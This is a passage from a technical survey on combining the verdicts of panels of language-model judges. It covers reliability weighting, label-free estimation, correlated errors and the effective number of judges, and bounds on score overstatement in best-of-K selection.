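Even if the new answers are just like those in the calibration set, a small set gives only a rough estimate of $p_i$. The logarithm makes this worse when $p_i$ is near 1, where a few lucky items change the weight a lot. If a judge with a true accuracy of 90% is tested on 20 labelled items, it gets them all right about one time in eight, and its estimated weight is then infinite.

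Noisy weights can make a panel less accurate than equal votes would. If three judges each have a true accuracy of 75%, equal votes are best and give a panel accuracy of 84.4%. By ordinary luck, the judges might get 18, 15 and 12 right on 20 labelled items, which gives estimated weights of 2.20, 1.10 and 0.41. The first judge then outweighs the other two combined, so the panel's accuracy falls to that of a single judge, 75%. With 20 labels per judge, chance gives one judge this much weight about one time in three. With 50 labels it happens about 8% of the time, and with 200 almost never.

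Berend and Kontorovich study two remedies. One is to use accuracy minus one half as the weight, which is nearly proportional to the log-odds for judges close to 50% and cannot become infinite. It gives too little credit to an excellent judge, but they conjecture that, when accuracies are known, this never costs more than 6.25 percentage points. The other remedy is to add imaginary results to the record before calculating the log-odds. If a judge got $k$ of $m$ items right, its weight becomes

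$$\hat w = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the imaginary right and wrong verdicts. The formula gives the best possible weights if the judges' true accuracies follow a Beta distribution with those parameters. With one imaginary verdict of each kind, a perfect 20 out of 20 gives a weight of 3.04.

Two simulations, each with five judges, compared the methods. The first set the judges' accuracies to make the gap between the two formulas as wide as possible. Plain log-odds did worst with very few labels but best from about 13 labels per judge onwards. The second drew each judge's accuracy at random between 0 and 1, and plain log-odds needed about 60 labels per judge to overtake accuracy minus one half. The weights with imaginary results did best throughout the second simulation, as they had to, because it drew accuracies from exactly the distribution that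 their formula assumed.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine what the weights shrink towards. Adding one imaginary right verdict and one wrong one pulls every judge towards 50% accuracy. The three equal judges then get weights of 1.85, 0.98 and 0.37, so the lucky one still outvotes the other two. Pulling each judge towards the panel's average works better. With 15 imaginary right verdicts and 5 wrong ones, which match the average accuracy of 75%, the weights are 1.55, 1.10 and 0.73. Any two judges now outvote the third, and the panel's accuracy returns to 84.4%. However, a judge that really is much better than the rest then needs more labels before its weight reflects that. The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how much the judges truly differ, and a panel of three gives little evidence about that.

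Proven guarantees require far more labels than the simulations suggest. Berend and Kontorovich give a test, based only on observed results, for whether the estimated log-odds are safe to use. The probability that the test passes and the panel still errs is at most the sum of $1/\sqrt{m_i}$ over the judges, where $m_i$ is the number of labels for judge $i$. With five judges, each needs 10,000 labels to bring this bound down to 5%.

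### Weights for whole rankings

The log-odds formula extends directly to the Kemeny ranking. If each judge $j$ has its own probability $p_j$ of ordering a pair correctly, in place of the single $p$ of the earlier error model, the most likely true order is the one that minimises

$$\sum_j w_j \times (\text{number of pairs on which judge } j \text{ disagrees with the order}),$$

with the same weights $w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ as before. For other rules the weights have no such derivation, although they are simple to apply.

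Weighted Borda multiplies each judge's points by its weight:

$$\text{Borda}_w(a) = \sum_{j} w_j\,\big(n - r_j(a)\big).$$

This is the same as ordering by weighted mean rank. The method became known in the early 2000s through metasearch, which merges the result lists of several search engines. Its developers weighted each engine by its average precision on a set of training queries, which is high when the relevant documents come near the top. Like a panel's weights, these come from labelled data, but they aren't log-odds, and they differ less between good and mediocre engines than log-odds would.

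The weighted median scores each candidate by the rank at which the judges' weights, added in order from its best rank to its worst, reach half of the total weight. In the earlier five-judge example, three judges ranked the answers A, B, C, D and two ranked them B, C, D, A. If the three each have an accuracy of 0.7 and the two each have 0.9, the two have 4.39 of the total weight of 6.94. A's weighted median is then 4 and B's is 1, so B wins, whereas the unweighted median put A first.

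The two rules differ most when one judge holds more than half the weight, as the 0.9 judge does on the panel of three. The weighted median and weighted Kemeny then both reproduce that judge's ranking exactly. Under weighted Borda, the other judges can still change the result. If the 0.9 judge ranks the answers A, B, C, D and the two 0.7 judges rank them B, C, D, A, then B beats A by 9.5 points to 6.6. Placing B above A is a mistake if errors really are independent from pair to pair. But if the strong judge got its weight by luck, the influence of the other judges is an advantage, because one judge can less easily decide the panel's ranking alone.

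### Estimating reliability without labels

All of these weights need labelled data. Without labels, one can still estimate reliability from how the judges agree with each other. The classic method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. For judges that pass or fail each answer, it works as follows:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being good, equal to the share of judges that passed it.
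2. Treat those probabilities as if they were labels, and estimate how often each judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. Estimate the overall share of good answers as well.
3. Use these error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is good. A verdict from a judge with low error rates now moves the probability further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

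Because every judge has separate error rates for good and bad answers, the method can recognise a judge that passes nearly everything.

Weighting judges by their estimated accuracy can overturn a majority, as an example with one accuracy per judge shows. Suppose three judges give verdicts on 100 answers, half of them good. All three agree on 60 answers, and judge 1 is alone against the other two on 5, judge 2 on 10 and judge 3 on 25. Taking the majority as correct at first gives the judges accuracies of 95%, 90% and 75%. By the third round of estimation, judge 1's lone dissents are rated more likely right than wrong. The estimates settle at 98%, 86% and 71%. With the resulting log-odds weights, judge 1 outweighs the other two combined and so decides every case.

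With three judges one can find the same answer directly. Two judges with independent errors agree at a rate $a_{12}$ that satisfies $2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$. There is one such equation for each pair of judges, and together they give

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}.$$

In the example the agreement rates are 85%, 70% and 65%, which gives $p_1 = 0.98$. (An accuracy of 0.02 fits equally well, so one has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.)

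The formula cannot distinguish judges that agree because they are right from judges that agree because they make the same mistakes. If judge 2 is a copy of judge 1, they always agree with each other, and both agree with judge 3 equally often. The right-hand side is then exactly 1, so the method rates both copies as perfect.

### Estimating reliability from comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method is for verdicts on single items. *Who can we trust?* considers it a poor fit for panels that compare answers in pairs, and proposes a model called BT-σ instead. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, written with the logarithms of the strengths, $s_i = \log \gamma_i$, and gives each judge $k$ a parameter $\sigma_k$:

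$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}.$$

A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ gives preference probabilities that change sharply with differences in strength, while one with a large $\sigma_k$ stays close to 50–50 in every comparison. A program fits the strengths and the $\sigma_k$ together to these probabilities. The equations for the best-fitting strengths multiply each judge's evidence by $1/\sigma_k$, so this factor acts as a reliability weight.

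The judges were eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. On SummEval, each judge compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Every pair appeared in both orders, and averaging the two results removed the effect of position. On Topical-Chat, the judges compared six replies in each of 60 conversations, again on four qualities. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

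| Method | Needs labels | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | no | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | no | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Bradley–Terry after calibrating each judge | yes | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ | no | 50.5 | 59.8 |

BT-σ matched or beat calibration with human labels, even though the calibration used the test data itself. Most of the improvement over plain averaging came from the Bradley–Terry model, however. The weights added only about one point and slightly lowered the correlation on two of the eight qualities. On SummEval, the weighted panel of eight judges was barely better than its best member, Gemma-2-9B, which scored 50.4. But finding the best judge requires labels, and using the panel does not.

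The weights follow consistency more closely than correctness. On SummEval, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 0.90 with a judge's freedom from cycles and 0.72 with its agreement with humans. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has no cycles, so BT-σ would give it a high weight. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges that a consistent majority with a shared bias can carry that bias into the final ranking, and that no method without labels can tell such a majority from a correct one. BT-σ also needs the judges' token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

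### Judges that want different things

A single weight assumes that judges differ only in how well they follow one common standard. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for differences in what the judges prefer. In its simplest version, the log-odds that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ are

$$c_k (s_i - s_j) + u_k (v_i - v_j).$$

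The first part is BT-σ's model with $c_k = 1/\sigma_k$, where $s$ is the panel's consensus and $c_k$ is judge $k$'s sensitivity to it. In the second part, $v$ is some other property of the answers, such as polish, and $u_k$ is how much judge $k$ favours or penalises it. To keep the parts separate, the model requires $v$ to be uncorrelated with $s$ and the $u_k$ to sum to zero across the panel. The model can include several such properties.

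Their example has three answers to a coding problem. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert judge ranks A first, and two general-purpose judges rank B first. All three judges are equally sensitive to the consensus, so reliability weights like those in BT-σ cannot explain the split. The full model can, but its consensus still ranks B first. Its output shows that one judge disagrees for a systematic reason, and someone who knows that this judge is the expert has to act on that information.

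In a simulation where six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding, the full model found the correct order of 12 candidates in 48 of 50 runs. The version with sensitivity alone found it in 35, and a model that pooled all judges equally never did. On real data, Yu and colleagues tested how well each model predicted held-out verdicts.

| Data | Full model | Sensitivity only | Equal weights |
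|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| In-house data | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Sensitivity weights made almost no difference here, and nearly all the gain came from modelling the judges' tastes. But the test measured how well the model predicted each judge's verdicts, and a model that accounts for a judge's biases will predict those verdicts well whether or not the consensus has become more accurate.

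Sensitivity weights did help when Yu and colleagues added judges that were simply noisy. With the most noise added to the Chatbot Arena data, the ranking's stability score was 0.21 with equal weights, 0.46 with sensitivity weights and 0.82 with the full model. Bias was more damaging. They added a source that always favoured one group of candidates and supplied about as many comparisons as the rest of the panel combined. The full model's new ranking correlated with its original ranking at 0.62 on UltraFeedback, but only 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on Chatbot Arena. With sensitivity weights alone, the correlations were −0.27, −0.12 and 0.06. On the in-house data, every method's ranking was partly reversed.

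High sensitivity may also be a warning sign. In the Chatbot Arena analysis, the judge GLM-4.5-Air had unusually high sensitivity and unusually strong preferences of its own. Yu and colleagues treat it as an outlier with too much influence on the result, although weighting judges by sensitivity alone would have ranked it among the best.

### Which reliability to measure

Even when labels are available, the right weights depend on whether the panel has to choose the better of two answers or rank whole systems. A judge can be good at one task and poor at the other, depending on how its errors are distributed. Suppose that system P writes the better answer on 60% of prompts and system Q on the other 40%. A judge that gets 30% of comparisons wrong at random gives P 54% of the wins, so over enough prompts it ranks the systems correctly. A judge that gets only 15% wrong, always in favour of Q, gives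 P 45% and ranks them wrongly. The log-odds formula would still give the second judge about twice the weight of the first.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) measured how well judges rank systems. The 48 judges were eight reward models and ten language models, with each language model asked for a verdict in four ways. Every judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, and Gera and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, and a reward model with only eight billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of choosing between single answers, were not always better at ranking systems.

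How a judge was asked for its verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for a mark from 0 to 100, or a verbal grade from "very bad" to "very good", worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference answer. Direct comparison had done better in Landesberg's experiment on pairs of single answers. The two results are compatible because ties between single answers matter less when a judge's marks are averaged over 500 prompts. But they show that reliability depends on the prompt and the task as well as the judge, so a weight measured for one combination may be wrong for another.

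Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias, meaning how unevenly it over- or underrated particular systems compared with human votes. More biased judges tended to rank systems less well (correlation −0.56). Many of the biases were common to most of the judges. Most overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first, and the median judge ranked an older version of GPT-4 38th, while humans ranked it 27th. Reweighting the judges does little to correct an error that nearly all of them make. But the human votes came from a different set of prompts, so some of the apparent bias may reflect that difference.

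When a panel selects among answers to one prompt, only agreement within prompts matters. In Landesberg's main experiment, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Selection uses only the remaining variance, which is within prompts. He repeated the analysis with five judges on 500 prompts. Recovery, in the last column, is the judge's gain over random choice as a percentage of the gain from always picking the best answer.

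| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, but it understates the differences between them. GPT-4.1-mini's overall correlation is only about a fifth higher than Gemini-2.5-flash's, while its recovery is nearly twice as high. Weighting judges in proportion to overall correlation would therefore give the weaker ones too much influence. Fitting a judge's scores to the labels with a rising curve does not solve this. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because such a curve cannot change the order of two answers.

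A judge's weight also depends on how difficult its calibration set is. Landesberg's data included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, but he left these answers out of the main analysis. Including them raised the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 67.6% to 88.2%. Its log-odds weight would have risen from 0.74 to 2.01, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. If the judges on a panel are calibrated on different sets, the one with the easiest set gets the most influence.

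Most of these tests compared answers from different models or from one model given different instructions, but best-of-K selection usually draws all its candidates from a single model with the same instructions. Landesberg tested that case in a pilot with 24 prompts, using labels from GPT-5.2. The judge's overall correlation with the labels was 0.70, higher than in the main experiment, but its recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had too few prompts to estimate recovery precisely, but a calibration set drawn from a single model with the same instructions matches how a panel will be used in best-of-K selection.

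## How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

Judges that make the same mistakes partly repeat each other, so a panel can provide far less evidence than its size suggests. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. In two recent studies of panels with three to eleven judges, this number ranged from about 1.4 to 3.8.

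### The jury theorem

The idea that more judges give better verdicts goes back to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each judge is right with the same probability $p$, and they err independently. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, for example, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 90% on a panel of nine and 98% on a panel of twenty-five. If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

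Judges are independent, in the sense used here, when one judge's mistake on an item does not make another's mistake on it more likely. Their verdicts can still be related, since good judges often agree because they are right. Without independence, the same individual accuracies can give very different majority accuracies. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always err together, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If they always err in pairs, two of the three are wrong on 45% of items, so the majority's accuracy falls to 55%.

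### The effective number of judges

Let each judge's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the mean correlation between two judges' errors. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

The second term is the judge-specific error, which shrinks as judges are added. The first term is the shared error, which stays the same however large the panel is. Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the effective number is

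$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Leslie Kish popularised this formula in survey research, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. Measuring $r$ requires trusted labels.

| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
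| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

### Nine judges on three datasets

Kohli measured the effective number for nine judges from seven model families: two GPT-4o models, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

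To find out how well the panel would do if its judges were independent, Kohli simulated one:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed.
2. Within each group, record how often each judge gives each verdict for each correct label.
3. For every item, draw a verdict for each judge separately from those frequencies and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The simulated judges have the same accuracy, typical confusions and trouble with ambiguous items as the real ones, but judges in the same group no longer err on the same items. The table compares the simulation with the real panel and includes a further test on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

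| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Real panel, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

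On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than independence would predict. The nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The mean error correlation on MNLI was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies (Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60). Five judges gave 90% of the effective number of independent opinions that nine did. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number fell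 to 1.94.

Some of the shared error comes from the items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. A judge that gives another defensible answer on such an item counts as wrong. However, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Sorting items into three groups is a coarse way to control for difficulty. With ten groups, the share of the MNLI shortfall that difficulty explained rose from 7% to 13.5%, and a better measure of difficulty for language models might explain more. That would change the explanation of the shortfall, but not how often the panel is wrong.

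### Why weighting recovered so little

Kohli also tested whether a better aggregation rule could make up the shortfall. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy, using the correct labels, and the other was Dawid and Skene's, which needs no labels. Dawid and Skene's method produced the largest gain, raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% and closing 10.5% of the shortfall, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Accuracy weights gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

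Kohli concludes that correlation between judges is the problem and that no weighting scheme can solve it, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy are nearly equal and can rarely overturn a majority. Using only the best judge is also a form of weighting, and by the table's figures it would close 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying the best judge requires labels, as did setting the accuracy weights.

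The strength of the best single judge is compatible with Verga and colleagues' finding that a pool of three small models matched human judgement better than GPT-4, because the two studies use different comparisons. GPT-4 was not a member of that pool, and Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual judge. Kohli compared the panel with its own best member, identified using the correct labels. On MNLI, the panel reached 72.0%, well above the nine judges' average of 67.5% but only just above the best judge's 71.8%. Someone with enough labels to identify the best judge may do better with that judge alone, using a ninth of the calls.

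### Independence and accuracy

A panel with a higher effective number can have a less accurate majority. The three judges who always err in pairs have an error correlation of 0.29 and an effective number of 1.9, and their majority is right 55% of the time. Three identical judges have an effective number of only 1, but their majority is right 70% of the time. This can happen because the formula describes how precise the judges' average is, while the accuracy of a majority also depends on how many judges err at once.

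*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same mismatch in real panels. It compared small open models with recent frontier models on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Mean accuracy of a judge | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
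| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies were the most accurate panel and the least independent. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the weaker open models raised the effective number of independent opinions, because frontier and open models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), but it did not raise accuracy above that of the three alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the others, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% accuracy against 68.0% for the three frontier models. Independence is therefore more useful when the judges are about equally good.

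The effective number matters most for deciding how much confidence a result deserves. If ten judges each compare two sources of answers on 100 prompts, treating the results as 1,000 separate votes can make a difference look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues counted votes separately on repeated samples from one RewardBench category and found a significant difference in 79% of them. When they counted each prompt as one observation, they found a significant difference in 52%.

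### Weights from the error covariance

Several methods try to use the pattern of dependence instead of ignoring it. The simplest gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the judges' errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the weighted average with the smallest error variance has weights

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

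Harry Markowitz used the same mathematics to choose investments whose risks offset each other. Suppose three judges have errors of the same size. The first two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third judge's errors are independent of both. The weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, so the two similar judges together have only slightly more influence than the third.

The method assumes that the covariances are known and that no judge is biased on average. It can also produce negative weights. If one judge's errors are typically twice as large as another's and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the worse judge gets a weight of −0.33 and the better judge gets 1.33. Subtracting the worse judge's score cancels part of the better judge's error, but only if the correlation really is that high. A panel of nine has 36 correlations to estimate, so some estimates will be wrong by chance.

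Kohli tested a version based on correlations, but the results were unstable. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench, closing about a fifth of the shortfall, but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. If all judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, so the method does no better than a simple average. Because the weights add up to one, no choice of weights can reduce an error that every judge makes to the same degree.

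### The Ising model

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model yes-or-no votes with equations that physicists developed for magnets, whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Given the correct label $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

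$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big).$$

The $h_j$ terms describe how readily each judge votes yes, and $W_{jk}$ describes how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote yes together. If the $W_{jk}$ are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also counts pairs of votes, because agreement between two judges is then evidence in itself.

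Correlation between judges does not always limit what can be learned from a panel. As an extreme example, suppose that on bad answers the judges vote almost independently, each choosing yes half the time, while on good answers they nearly all vote the same way, with yes and no equally likely. Each judge's vote is a coin toss in both cases, so a method that assumes independence cannot tell good answers from bad. But a rule that measures how strongly the panel agrees identifies the good answers almost perfectly once there are enough judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a less artificial version, in which every judge is better than chance and the method that assumes independence still makes a fixed share of errors however many judges there are.

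The gain in these examples depends on the judges' pattern of agreement differing between good and bad answers, and on estimating that pattern accurately. Ten judges require 45 pair terms for each label, and the model still leaves out any dependence among three or more judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the classical methods in tests with ten judges on relevance, toxicity and summaries.

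### Separating quality from shared biases

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that the judges' scores depend on hidden factors. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. For numerical scores, their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Its entries show which judges remain related after allowing for all the others.
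2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for the few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the rest as confounders.
4. Weight the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

A second version handles verdicts and preferences. It finds three groups of judges with no direct links between one group and another, and uses the joint pattern of their scores to separately estimate the effects of quality and a confounder.

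Neither version needs labels, but the third step relies on quality being the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If all the judges respond more to length than to quality, the method treats length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where this is a risk. The proof for numerical scores also requires the judges' links to quality and to each confounder to be orthogonal, or nearly so. If quality raises every judge's score, a confounder must then raise some judges' scores and lower others', which a shared preference for long answers does not do.

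Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, the first version always came closest to the human scores. The largest improvement they report is on UltraFeedback, where error was 26.8% lower than with majority vote but only 9% lower than with a plain average of the judges' scores. On the other six datasets, the second version always did better than plain averaging, by 1 to 13 points, while the first version did worse than averaging on three. The choice of version therefore matters as much as the decision to model confounders.

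In a set of peer reviews, the first confounder the method found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which fits a known bias of language-model judges. In a safety dataset, the correlation with length was only 0.12. Such correlations help interpret a hidden factor but do not prove what caused it.

A method that suits one pattern of shared error can be wrong for another. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a small labelled set to choose between plain majority vote and rules that discount correlated judges. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure selected majority vote every time.

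### Does the result apply to other panels?

The effective number of independent opinions varies between studies, but it is far below the number of judges. Kohli found about two and estimates that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6. In Hossain and colleagues' study, ten small-model judges reached 3.5 and a mixed panel reached 3.8. Other evidence also suggests that shared errors are common, so the low figure is probably not peculiar to Kohli's tasks and models.

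*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which matches the high correlation among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers, but Kim and colleagues showed that the errors carry over when a model marks others against its own answers, because it then accepts the mistakes it shares with them.

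Adding a different kind of judge may not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial decision models that also mark text against criteria. Errors were correlated even across the two kinds of judge. The study could not establish whether the cause was similar training, criteria that all the judges read too literally, or disagreement among the human raters.

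The strongest support for the objection comes from Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, who asked eight frontier models where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. The judges often disagreed. Their mean pairwise kappa was about 0.4, and when the advertisement was marked as sponsored it ranged from 0.57 for how visible the advertisement was to 0.14 for how likely people were to click on it. Dependence therefore varies with the question, even within one panel. (Kappa measures agreement on right and wrong verdicts alike, so it cannot be put into the formula in place of $r$.)

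Despite the judges' disagreements, their majority vote did only about as well as the best single judge, with 47.9% against 48.1% when the advertisement was marked as sponsored and 50.4% against 50.3% when it was not. Five of the judges generally agreed more with each other than with the other three. Seven of the eight also made the same error with unmarked advertisements, preferring a position after the end of the answer, while people preferred one late in the text. Ai and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on human preferences from the same task, and it beat the majority vote of all eight judges in both conditions, with 50.5% for marked advertisements and 55.8% for unmarked ones.

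## What does searching for high scores do to a panel?

The candidates in the studies of shared error above were not chosen for their scores, but the winner in best-of-K selection is. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the panel overrates it, and usually both reasons contribute. If sixteen answers are equally good, for example, the panel picks the one it overrates most, so its score for that answer is too high even if its errors average zero over all sixteen.

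### Shared and judge-specific error

In the earlier formula, a judge's score was the target quality $q$ plus a prompt offset $b_j$ and an error $e_j$. Afrin and Shihab split that error into a shared part $c$ and a judge-specific part $u_j$:

$$e_j(x,a) = c(x,a) + u_j(x,a).$$

If every judge on the panel likes long answers, that belongs to $c$. If only one judge has a weakness for bullet points, that belongs to its $u_j$. Averaging the scores of $J$ judges gives

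$$R(x,a) = q(x,a) + \bar b(x) + z(x,a), \qquad z = c + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j u_j,$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean offset and $z$ is the panel's mean error. Its variance follows the earlier formula for a panel's average error. Take four judges whose errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Half of each judge's error variance is then shared, and the variance of $z$ is $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$. (The effective number of judges is 1.6.)

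### Bounds on overstatement and regret

How far can the winner's score exceed its quality? Afrin and Shihab's answer assumes that the mean error is light-tailed, so that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a number $v$ such that, for every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z} \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

A normal error with mean zero meets this condition with $v$ equal to its variance. For other errors $v$ may have to be larger, so it is called the variance bound. The derivation then takes five steps:

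1. The winner's overstatement is $\bar b$ plus its own mean error, which cannot be larger than the largest mean error among the K candidates. It is therefore enough to bound the expected value of $\max_k z_k$.
2. The exponential function curves upwards, so for any $\lambda > 0$, $e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda \max_k z_k}]$.
3. The largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum, so the right-hand side is at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$.
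4. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$.
5. This holds for every positive $\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

The bound on regret needs one more comparison. Let $\hat a$ be the winner and $a^*$ the best of the K candidates. The panel scored $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^*$, and the offset is the same for both, so

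$$q(a^*) - q(\hat a) \le z(\hat a) - z(a^*).$$

At worst, the winner has the highest error and the best candidate has the lowest. The expected value of each of these errors is within $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ of zero, so expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. Neither bound requires the candidates' errors to be independent.

The table gives these bounds for zero offset and judges with an error variance of 1. The last two columns instead give expected values, assuming that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and that quality also has a variance of 1.

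| Panel | $v$ | Overstatement bound, K = 16 | Overstatement bound, K = 256 | Normal case: overstatement, K = 16 | Normal case: regret, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
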